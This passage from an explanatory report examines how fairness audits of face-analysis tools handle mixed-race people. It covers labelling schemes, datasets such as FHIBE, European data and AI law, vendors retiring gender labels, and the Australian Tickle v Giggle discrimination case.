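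However, the exception leaves out less information than this suggests. Auditors who use it must justify the omission and still publish the number of people in the category and their selection rate, so anyone can calculate the missing ratio by dividing that rate by the highest rate. For a very small group, the ratio would be too imprecise to be very useful anyway.

People who don't state their race may be a bigger gap in these audits. The city's sample audit leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says auditors are not allowed to fill in missing answers with predictions, although *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reports an impression from regulators that exceptions were possible. The ban avoids the distortions that predicted race can cause. But if mixed-race applicants skip the question more often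 than others, perhaps because no box fits them, the audit will undercount them.

Better reporting would help and take little effort. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes that auditors disclose, among other things, their rules for leaving groups out, and notes that this requires no new demographic data. Auditors could also report how many people gave more than one race and which group those people were placed in. Readers could then work out how much the result might depend on that choice.

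### When coarse categories are enough

Despite these flaws, coarse categories have exposed serious errors. Gender Shades divided people only into "lighter" and "darker" and still found failures that companies later reduced. Mickel criticises poorly defined racial categories but thinks auditing for racial disparities would be very hard without any. Benthall and Haynes describe a dilemma in which ignoring race can leave inequality in place, while using racial categories can reinforce those categories.

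Coarse categories can show that a tool treats two large groups differently if the gap is too large for misplaced people to explain. Auditors can check this with simple arithmetic. In Gender Shades, IBM's tool misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Suppose one in ten of these women belonged in another group, and the tool misclassified all of them. Its error rate for the remaining women would still be (34.7 − 10) / 90, or about 27%, far above the 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. If the gap were only three points, misplaced people could explain all of it.

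Single labels can also be enough when, as in a study of racial profiling, only ascribed race matters.

But an audit with coarse categories can't show that a tool works well for people who have no category of their own. Suppose the tool in the invented audit improved for Black people, so that its error rates were 2% for both Black and white people but still 20% for mixed-race people. If the auditors left mixed-race people out, they would report 2% for both groups. If they split mixed-race people evenly between the two groups, they would report 3.8% for both. Either way, the audit would show no gap, although the tool got one in five mixed-race people wrong.

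## Ways to label faces without forcing one race

Auditors can report an error rate for mixed-race people only if the data identify them. Researchers have tried several kinds of label that don't force each face into a single race, including some that leave race out altogether. The table shows what each might record for Naomi, the invented American with a Black mother and a white father.

| Kind of label | Possible record for Naomi |
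|---|---|
| Several self-reported labels | Africa and Europe |
| All annotators' answers | Black 50%, White 45%, Asian 5% |
| Skin type | Fitzpatrick type IV |
| Skin colour with hue | Medium lightness, hue 28° |
| Separate facial features | Curly brown hair, full lips, narrow nose, creased eyelids |
| Continuous scores | African 0.50, Caucasian 0.42, Indian 0.06, Asian 0.02 |

Only the first row records how Naomi describes her own background. The others describe how she looks to people or to a program.

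### Several self-reported labels

Sony AI released FHIBE, a set of photographs for testing computer-vision systems, in 2025. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who agreed to take part and were paid. Each person chose one or more regions of ancestry (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or Oceania) and could add any of 22 subregions, such as Western Africa.

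Naomi could choose both Africa and Europe. But the form asks about ancestry, which doesn't always match race. Naomi's mother, whose family may have lived in Virginia for 300 years, might choose the Americas. Someone with a Black and a white South African parent might choose only Africa.

Few people in FHIBE chose more than one ancestry region. The supplementary tables of *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) list 11,349 ancestry entries for 10,941 faces. Everyone had to choose at least one region, so at most 408 faces (3.7%) can belong to people who chose several. With five or six faces per person, that is at most about 75 people, fewer than the 88 multiracial volunteers in the Chicago Face Database.

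Meta's Casual Conversations datasets also rely partly on self-reports. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) describes the first version, which has videos of 3,011 people who stated their own age and gender. Annotators added skin type. Version 2, from 2023, covers more attributes, including language and location. Neither version records race or ancestry, so neither would identify Naomi as mixed-race.

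A person's own answer is the standard for racial identity, so there is nothing better to check it against, even though nobody can verify it from a photograph. Ancestry answers also seem to be consistent. In a check of 70 samples, FHIBE's ancestry records from two data vendors had a Jaccard coefficient of 0.99. The coefficient divides the number of options found in both records by the number found in either, so "Africa and Europe" compared with "Africa" would score 0.5.

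A more practical objection is that self-reported data are expensive and tend to come with unusually tidy pictures, as *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) notes. A system that does well on those pictures may do worse on ordinary snapshots.

### All annotators' answers

Developers who rely on annotators could publish how many chose each label instead of only the majority's choice. Naomi's record would then show that observers are almost evenly split between "Black" and "White". This split is useful for studying how strangers treat her, but measuring it precisely takes many annotators. If half of all observers would call her Black, the share among ten annotators has a margin of error of 31 percentage points, and with 100 annotators the margin is still ten points.

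Meta's FACET dataset can record more than one skin tone for each person. FHIBE's comparison tables list about 134,000 entries across FACET's ten skin-tone groups, but only about 43,500 entries labeled "feminine" or "masculine". Each person therefore appears in about three tone groups on average, presumably because annotators chose different tones.

The spread of answers depends on who the annotators are. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) presents a dataset of human judgements about Flickr portraits and warns that its annotators were demographically unbalanced, so other people might judge the faces differently. Such differences can be large. In Lewis's experiment, British and African students gave nearly opposite answers for mixed-race faces. Auditors can record annotators' backgrounds and report each group's answers separately. FHIBE's creators asked their annotators for background information,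 but 50 of the 333 declined to give it.

Annotators also need to be able to tick several races or "can't tell". Otherwise, the spread of their answers won't show the difference between Naomi's face and the blurred picture of Martin.

### Skin type and skin colour

One advantage of skin scales for mixed-race people is that everyone has a place on them. But they measure only skin, so Naomi could have the same record as someone from southern India.

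The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to ultraviolet light. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* uses it because it is common, but acknowledges research that found it unreliable and less suitable for darker skin. The sociologist Ellis Monk published a ten-tone alternative in 2019, and *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) provides a dataset and benchmark for software that assigns Monk's tones. Ten tones allow finer distinctions, but they also give annotators more chances to disagree.

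People often disagree about skin tone even on Fitzpatrick's six-step scale. When FHIBE's own experts judged apparent skin tone, their agreement with the labels two vendors had collected was only 0.53 and 0.48, compared with 0.81 and 0.84 for hair type. Many of the disagreements may be between neighbouring tones, which matters less if auditors merge the scale into two or three broad groups.

Another option is to measure hue as well as lightness. If a colour has more red than green and more green than blue, as skin usually does, a common formula for its hue is

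hue = 60° × (G − B) / (R − B)

Here R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue. A hue of 0° is red and 60° is yellow. If the average skin colour in Naomi's photograph is (170, 135, 105), her hue is 60° × 30 / 65, or about 28°.

Most skin scales tie each lightness to one hue. FHIBE's darkest colour sample has a hue of 21° and its lightest 34°, so someone with dark, yellowish skin has no exact match. Measuring hue separately would record how yellow their skin is. It probably adds little to comparisons like the one in Gender Shades, since Muthukumar and colleagues found that hue varied little across portraits from the parliaments used in Gender Shades. It might help more when comparing groups whose skin is similar in lightness.

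Hue also changes with the light, so a warm lamp can make anyone's skin look yellower. Photographers can correct for this by including a card with known colours in the picture, but that doesn't help with photographs already taken without one.

### Why skin type alone is not enough

Skin-type labels may partly reflect other facial features. Doh tested this on ChatGPT and Gemini using two grey-scale pictures from an earlier psychology experiment. One was an average of Black men's faces and the other an average of white men's faces. The pictures were equally bright, but people in the original experiment had seen the Black face as darker.

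Doh asked each model ten times whether the faces differed in brightness and, if so, which was darker. Gemini chose the Black face all ten times, and ChatGPT chose it eight times. In its other two answers, ChatGPT gave the same average brightness, 196.32, for both faces.

This is weak evidence about AI models in general. Doh used only one pair of pictures, and the Black face was always on the left, so the models may have favoured that side. This well-known illusion may also have been in their training data. Newer models have since replaced both. But the experiment with people gives auditors a reason for caution, because human annotators assign many skin-type labels. If annotators judge skin partly by the nose and lips, two people with equally dark skin may get different labels.

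Even a perfect measurement of skin tone would miss much of what leads people to assign a race. Mickel notes that in Latin America, hair texture and facial structure also affect who counts as Black, so people with similar skin tones can be treated differently.

### Separate facial features

Researchers can label such features one by one to see which are linked to errors, which a single race label would hide. Doh describes a scheme in which Yucer and colleagues labelled faces from two existing datasets, VGGFace2 and RFW, by skin tone, eyelid type, nose shape, lip shape, hair colour and hair texture. They found that face-recognition models did worse on people with darker skin, wider noses or monolids (eyelids without a visible crease), and that the effects added up when a face had several of these features.

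This scheme can describe Naomi as easily as anyone else. Her brother might share her nose and lips but have lighter skin and straighter hair, and the labels would show both the similarities and the differences.

Combining features can leave very few people in each group, though. A scheme with six skin types, four hair types and two options each for eyelids, noses and lips has 192 combinations. If FHIBE's 1,981 people were spread evenly across these, each combination would have about ten people. Auditors can instead study one feature at a time, or use a statistical model to estimate each feature's effect while holding the others constant. Such a model can miss an effect specific to one combination.

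Critics also worry that facial features will become race under another name. Hanna and colleagues call it "a grave error" to replace race with race-like categories that software finds in data, because people will still interpret them as race. They add that this replacement avoids addressing the real effects of race as a social category. Listing features such as noses and eyelids is different from letting software invent groups, but people could still misread those features as race. Doh responds that researchers should treat the features as things that people discriminate against, not as signs of a biological race.

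### Continuous scores

Neto and colleagues give each person a score for each of four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They added a four-output layer to a trained face-recognition network and trained only that layer, using pictures that each had one ethnicity label. They then averaged the scores across all of a person's pictures.

When the scores are averaged, one blurred picture of Martin has little effect among 20 good ones, but the averages still don't measure shares of ancestry.

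To test whether the scores matter, Neto and colleagues removed half the people in one group from the training data for a face-recognition system. Accuracy on African faces was 92.8% when they kept the half with the highest African scores, 91.9% when they kept a random half, and 90.0% when they kept the half with the lowest scores. For Asian and Caucasian faces, which half they kept made almost no difference, so the scores capture something useful only for some groups.

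They also used the scores to choose which half of the whole training set to remove. Average accuracy was 91.75%, the same as after random removal, but accuracy varied much less between the four groups, with a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points instead of 1.62. African and Asian faces gained about one point each, while Caucasian faces lost almost two. Some of the improvement in equality therefore came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces, the group with the best results.

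The main objection is still that balancing a dataset this way may remove many of its mixed-race faces. The test can't show whether this harms mixed-race people, because the test set also gives each person one label. A developer could instead use the same scores to keep people with two fairly high scores in the dataset.

### The proposal to drop race categories

Doh and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers should stop using race categories where possible. Auditors would instead record the traits that lead to discrimination in a particular setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality. These traits vary by place. Doh gives the example of Romani people in Europe, who face discrimination but have no category of their own in American race schemes. Under the proposal, researchers would choose the traits with the affected communities, who Doh says need real power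 over the decision from the start.

Such traits can easily turn back into categories. Doh cites a Swiss study of online recruitment that combined applicants' language, nationality and names but ended up comparing just two groups. The economist Rose offers a more flexible method, a "race function" that converts each combination of traits into percentages for how people would perceive someone's race. For Naomi, it might give 70% Black and 30% white. But someone still has to choose the races and justify the percentages.

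The strongest objection is that racial discrimination is hard to measure without racial categories. In an invented example, a tool gets the gender wrong for 20% of Black women and 2% of South Asian women, whatever their skin tone. An audit includes 100 women from each group. Sixty of the Black women and 40 of the South Asian women have dark skin, and the rest have medium skin.

| Audit sorts women by | Error rates | Gap |
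|---|---|---|
| Race | Black 20%, South Asian 2% | 18 points |
| Skin tone | Dark 12.8%, medium 9.2% | 3.6 points |

The tool treats the two races very differently, but auditors who look only at skin tone miss most of the gap. Looking at hair and facial features too would probably reveal more of it. If the auditors leave out the feature that causes the errors, they might never discover the cause.

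Racial categories also matter in politics, law and public health. Doh writes that some American civil rights groups opposed letting people tick several races on official forms because they feared losing political influence, even though they rejected the idea of separate biological races. US law protects racial groups from some practices that disproportionately disadvantage them, especially in employment. Doh also quotes researchers who found that places that stopped using the term "race" did not start routinely monitoring the ethnic groups affected by racism.

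Doh accepts that race categories are sometimes necessary, but thinks outsiders should not impose them or treat them as universal. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the call to abandon race categories suggests. For American audits, at least, the best solution may be to let people report their own races, choosing as many as they want, and to also record the physical features that could explain an error.

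### CIRCSheets

Mickel introduced CIRCSheets, a questionnaire for developers about the race categories in their datasets, at FAccT 2024, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Under Mickel's proposal, developers keep their categories but explain why they chose them, who decides which one a person belongs to, and whether the dataset will be used in other countries. One section covers how the dataset categorises multiracial people and whether it allows more than one answer.

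Mickel filled in a sheet for the COMPAS dataset as an example. Many answers were "unclear" or "unknown". The dataset gives each defendant one category, but its documentation doesn't explain how people who belong to several were classified. Someone like Naomi could be listed under "African-American", "Caucasian" or "Other". A researcher who read the sheet would at least know not to draw conclusions about mixed-race defendants from these data.

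A questionnaire is most useful before a project starts, because it can't recover answers that nobody collected. If the developers of a new dataset find that they can't answer the question about multiracial people well, they can still change the form they use to collect data. Mickel checked the questions with scholars of race and sociology but did not test whether answering them leads developers to make better choices. She also warns that the questionnaire will be less useful if people treat it as another checklist.

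### Consent, cost and European law

Asking people about themselves requires their cooperation. Researchers built many older face datasets by copying pictures from the web without asking, and *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* notes that developers have had to change or withdraw some prominent ones. IBM, for example, discontinued Diversity in Faces, which had detailed annotations of facial features, after it became known that the people pictured had not explicitly consented.

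FHIBE's participants can withdraw at any time. When someone does, Sony releases a new version without their pictures and tells users to delete the old one, but this doesn't affect software already developed with the data. Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, presumably because of those states' privacy laws. This leaves out the two most populous US states and many mixed-race Americans.

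According to Hutiri and Hoag, collecting FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, or $156 per person. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000, and neither figure includes the work of 25 staff members. At $156 per person, collecting images of 900 mixed-race people would cost about $140,000, although finding them might cost extra. Many university researchers could not afford this, though a large company could.

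FHIBE's terms also forbid using the dataset to infer anyone's race or gender, or to evaluate tools for "biometric categorisation". Auditors therefore need other data to test race classifiers, and probably gender classifiers too.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin. Doh names explicit consent and a significant public interest as two of the narrow exceptions. Many European countries instead use indirect indicators such as nationality, parents' country of birth or the language spoken at home. These indicators would often miss Naomi if she and her parents had been born in France and spoke French.

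Labeling facial features instead of race may not avoid the legal problem. The GDPR covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, and a detailed list of someone's skin tone, hair texture and eyelid type might do so. Auditors collecting either kind of data in Europe should therefore plan to ask for explicit consent.

### Error rates for overlapping groups

Auditors can calculate error rates for overlapping groups, although most fairness measures assume that groups don't overlap. They count each person in every group that person belongs to, then divide the number of errors in each group by the number of people in it. The table shows these rates for the earlier invented audit of a gender classifier.

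| Group | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who is Black | 130 of 1,100 | 11.8% |
| Everyone who is white | 58 of 1,100 | 5.3% |
| Both Black and white | 40 of 200 | 20.0% |
| Only Black | 90 of 900 | 10.0% |
| Only white | 18 of 900 | 2.0% |

The first two rows use people's own answers but count the 200 mixed-race people twice. Their 40 errors raise both error rates, which hides how often the tool is wrong about mixed-race people. Auditors should also report this group's error rate separately if the group is large enough.

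FHIBE's published results use only the first step. Someone who chose Africa and Europe counts in both groups, and the tables have no row for people who chose both. In the subregion results, someone who chose "Africa" without a subregion counts in all five African subregions, so missing detail counts the same way as mixed ancestry.

Overlap also affects significance tests, because the usual test for comparing two groups assumes that they have no members in common. One solution is to compare each group with everyone outside it. In the example, the tool gets 11.8% of Black people wrong and 2.0% of people who are not Black. No one is in both groups, so the usual test works.

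Auditors who want to compare all Black people with all white people can use bootstrapping to estimate how much the gap in error rates varies by chance. They draw 2,000 people at random from the 2,000 in the audit, with some people appearing several times and others not at all, calculate both error rates, and repeat this thousands of times. If the dataset has several photographs of each person, as FHIBE does, they should draw people rather than photographs, because a tool that gets one picture of Naomi wrong will probably get others wrong too.

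## Whether tools should predict race and gender at all

Better labels can make an audit more accurate, but people still disagree about whether a tool should guess anyone's race or gender at all. Some want developers to improve the guesses, because errors have fallen quickly when companies worked on them. Others would allow guesses only where a mistake does little harm to the person in the picture. Others want companies to stop, because no photograph shows how someone identifies. The largest vendors have also reached different conclusions.

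### What the large vendors offer

IBM went furthest. In June 2020 its chief executive told members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). He said IBM opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

Google had dropped the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service earlier that year and replaced them with words such as "person". A spokesperson said this was because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*. This was probably the service that had called Sojourner Truth a "gentleman". Removing two words may leave other gendered labels, such as "waitress" and "military woman", which VentureBeat mentions in systems from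 companies like Microsoft.

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire predictions of gender, age, emotion, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that customers could misuse such labels in ways that led to stereotyping, discrimination or "unfair denial of services". It has since fully retired only gender and emotion, according to its *Face detection, attributes, and input data*. Customers who want the other predictions can email the company and describe a responsible use.

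Google's reason, that appearance can't reveal gender, implies that no customer should get the label, even for a good purpose. Microsoft's reason, the risk of misuse, allows exceptions, and the company said it would keep using the retired capabilities in Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. A blind user may want to know what a sighted person would notice about someone across the room, and a description of appearance is enough for that.

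Amazon still sells gender labels through AWS's *detect-faces*, which lets developers request gender as one of a face's attributes. A separate function of the same product recognises celebrities and can return their "known gender" as male, female, non-binary or unlisted. The celebrity function could therefore return "Nonbinary" for a non-binary actor whom *detect-faces* labels "Male".

Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's list of face attributes includes race. Smaller vendors, including Face++ in 2018 and Clarifai in 2020, have sold race labels. Withdrawals by large companies don't affect downloadable software such as the FairFace classifier, which researchers were still using to label race in 2026.

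### Counting an audience

A shop or an advertiser may want to know what share of the people who pass a screen are women. Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft's Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements* covered Microsoft's decision partly because it affected tools for measuring audiences. Audience measurement is the strongest argument for improving the predictions, because nobody acts on an individual label and the total can be right even when many labels are wrong.

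Suppose that t is the true share of women, the tool labels a share a of the women "male", and it labels a share b of the men "female". The share of people it labels "female" is then

m = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

and solving for t gives

t = (m − b) / (1 − a − b)

If 600 of a shop's 1,000 visitors are women, and its tool misclassifies 20% of the women and 2% of the men, the tool will label 480 women and 8 men "female". The shop will see 48.8% of visitors labeled female and conclude that most are men. But if the shop knows both error rates, it can calculate the true share, (0.488 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.6, without correcting individual labels.

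The correction is accurate only if the shop uses the right error rates. If its visitors include more dark-skinned women than the test set did, and the tool actually gets 30% of the women wrong, it will label 42.8% of visitors "female". The shop will correct this to 52% instead of the true 60%. To find the right error rates, the shop would need to check the tool on its own visitors, and if staff are already counting people by hand to do this, they may not need the tool. A website, which is AWS's own example of a suitable use, can simply ask its users.

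The formula also doesn't help with non-binary visitors, who would all be counted as men or women. That may be tolerable for a shop deciding which products to advertise, but it would be a more serious omission for a city using the same cameras to find out who visits its parks. In both cases, the people passing the camera have probably not agreed to be classified.

### Auditing image collections

Researchers also use classifiers to estimate the demographic makeup of image collections, as Wei and colleagues did with 56,000 generated faces. The faces didn't belong to real people, so a wrong label could not harm anyone. Ascribed race is also the right standard for a study of how viewers see those faces.

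If a company stopped predicting race entirely, it might be harder to show that an image generator draws nearly every doctor as a white man. This is a good argument for restricting predictions instead of ending them.

The loss would be smaller than it sounds, however, because people can label a sample by hand. If half the faces in a collection look female, a random sample of 400 will usually estimate that share to within about five percentage points. Software is more tempting for rare groups. If 2% of the faces belong to a group, 400 faces will include only about eight from that group, while 56,000 will include 1,120.

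But a classifier's errors also do the most damage in rare groups. If the software wrongly assigns 2% of the remaining 54,880 faces to the group, it adds about 1,100 false members, and roughly half of the faces with that label will be mislabeled.

### The EU's ban on inferring race

Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act bans biometric categorisation systems that sort people individually, based on their biometric data, to "deduce or infer" their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers both selling and using such a system.

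A shop in Paris that used software to guess each visitor's race would therefore probably break the law, even if it kept only the totals, because the software would still have to categorise each person. The ban applies however accurate the guesses are, so a developer could not avoid it by reducing the error rate for Black women or by allowing several races per person.

The Act exempts "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". This lets a developer check, for instance, whether a training set contains enough dark-skinned faces. Because the data must be "lawfully acquired", the exemption may not cover pictures copied from the web without consent. The GDPR's limits apply in any case.

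The Act's list of banned inferences does not include sex or gender ("sex life", which is on the list, refers to behaviour), so gender classification remains legal in principle. It probably falls under a separate heading of the Act, which treats categorising people by sensitive or protected attributes as high-risk. High-risk uses carry duties such as documentation, human oversight and accuracy testing. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

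Similarly, AWS forbids customers, in its documentation entry for emotions, from using the labels in ways that violate the AI Act, but the entry for gender has no such warning.

### Letting only women into an app

Giggle was an Australian social media app for women. Its founder, Sall Grover, used gender classification software from Kairos to keep men out. AWS advises its customers against using gender labels to make such decisions about access to a service. Kairos had withdrawn its ethnicity app in 2018.

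*Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Bromwich, 2024), the trial judgment in a lawsuit against the app, describes how the app screened new users. Each gave a phone number and took a selfie. The software admitted those whose faces it classified as female and showed the rest the message "oops you have not been verified please try again". Grover, her mother and a friend also reviewed the selfies of admitted users and blocked anyone who looked male to them.

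Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman whose birth certificate records her as female, joined in February 2021 after the software admitted her. Around September, Grover most likely saw the selfie while reviewing accounts, took Tickle for a man and blocked her. Tickle sent several polite emails asking for help, but she did not regain access, and she sued.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2024 | Federal Court, one judge | Indirect discrimination; A$10,000 in damages |
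| 15 May 2026 | Full Court of the Federal Court, three judges | Two acts of direct discrimination; A$20,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | High Court | Permission for a further appeal refused |

Bromwich had found only indirect discrimination, meaning that Giggle disadvantaged transgender women by requiring users to look like cisgender women. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination because nobody had proved that Grover knew Tickle was transgender when she blocked her.

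The three appeal judges disagreed. In their summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), they pointed out that the Sex Discrimination Act defines gender identity to include gender-related appearance. Grover had excluded Tickle, and then refused to readmit her, because of how she looked in the selfie. Sprintlaw's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* explains that, under this reading, what Grover knew did not matter. Grover had also argued that the app was a "special measure" to promote equality between men and women, but the judges held that this was no defence to a claim about gender identity.

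The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw too little chance of overturning the ruling on special measures. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), whose writer thinks the appeal judges were wrong, notes that such a refusal sets no precedent. The May ruling still binds lower federal courts.

None of the courts found that the software had broken the law, since it had let Tickle in. But their reasoning could matter for a classifier that turns a transgender woman away because her face looks male, since it also acts on her appearance without any information about her identity. Another case would have to decide whether that counts as direct discrimination by the app's owner. The appeal judges also stressed that Giggle had not relied on any of the Act's general exemptions and that organisations can apply for one.

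### What is known about Giggle's errors

The lawsuit revealed little about how often the software was wrong. Bromwich wrote that it "purportedly" detected gender with 94% accuracy, and that Grover said she had selected this level so that women with poor-quality selfies would still get in. A customer normally can't choose a tool's accuracy, only a threshold for its confidence score. The 94% may therefore have been a threshold, which would not measure how many labels were wrong.

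Even if the tool was 94% accurate for both women and men, it would have made many errors on Giggle's busiest days. Grover gave evidence that between 50 and 5,000 people tried to join each day. Suppose that 4,500 of 5,000 applicants were men. The software would have admitted 270 of the men and 470 of the 500 women, so more than a third of the new users would have been men. It would also have turned away the other 30 women.

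The app's procedures dealt much better with wrongful admissions than with wrongful rejections. Staff reviewed the people the software had admitted but got no notification when it rejected someone. A rejected woman could send an email, and Grover said in her written evidence that she could then look up the woman's selfie and let her in. Under cross-examination, however, she said that one of the app's addresses received hundreds or even thousands of emails, mostly abuse from men, and that staff routinely deleted them or left them unread.

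Darker-skinned women probably ran a higher risk of rejection, because Kairos's tool had done much worse on them in the August 2018 re-test. Kairos may have improved the tool by the time Giggle used it, and Giggle's threshold would have changed the error rates. But if the gap persisted, the app would have shut out many Black women, and its staff would have had no easy way to notice.

Whether the software was right about Tickle depends on the reference label. "Female" matched her own answer and her birth certificate, but not Grover's standard, which was sex at birth. A better classifier could not have resolved this dispute, because the two women disagreed about what the label should mean.

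The Giggle case strongly supports not letting predicted gender decide who may use a service, but gives weaker support to the idea that removing the software would be enough. Grover, not the software, excluded Tickle, and she judged by the same selfie. An app that admits only some people has to check them somehow, and checking photographs by hand leaves the same room for error. Asking users to state their gender would have avoided judging faces, but it would also have let in any man willing to lie, and Grover reported receiving more than 5,000 unwelcome applications soon after the launch.

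### Chatbots that describe people

A chatbot that can read images does not need a special function to predict race or gender, because a user can ask it to. Its maker decides how it should respond through training and written rules. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early model of this kind, that it had added refusals for most requests about sensitive traits. Companies have replaced their models repeatedly since then, so chatbots in late 2026 may respond differently.

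Unlike older tools, chatbots can describe a face without classifying it. A chatbot could mention Naomi's curly hair and brown skin and leave her race open. It could also tell a blind user that someone "looks like a woman to me, but I can't be sure", whereas Amazon's tool must return one of two gender labels. The EU's ban covers use as well as sale, so an employer in Europe who had a chatbot sort applicants' photographs by race would probably break the law.

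### When the label goes, so does the test

Microsoft's tool did best in the 2018 re-test. The company has since retired the gender label, which prevents customers from receiving wrong labels but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. An auditor could still point a phone running Seeing AI at printed portraits, but testing a thousand this way would take far longer than sending a thousand files to an online service.

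Auditors can test Amazon's Rekognition this way because it is still on sale. In 2019 AWS said it wanted to work with academics on standardised tests for face analysis, and noted that nobody can download Rekognition and test it elsewhere. Auditors can only send it pictures and record the results, as Raji and Buolamwini did.

Removing a label also doesn't remove what a network has learned. An image labeller that returns "person" for everyone may still return "necktie" more often for people it would once have called men. Auditors who have their own reference labels for the people in the pictures can look for such differences, but the tool's output will no longer show the mistake behind the differences. A company that retires a label but keeps using the classifier in its own products could make up for part of this loss by publishing the classifier's error rates for each subgroup, or by letting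 approved auditors test it on their own pictures.
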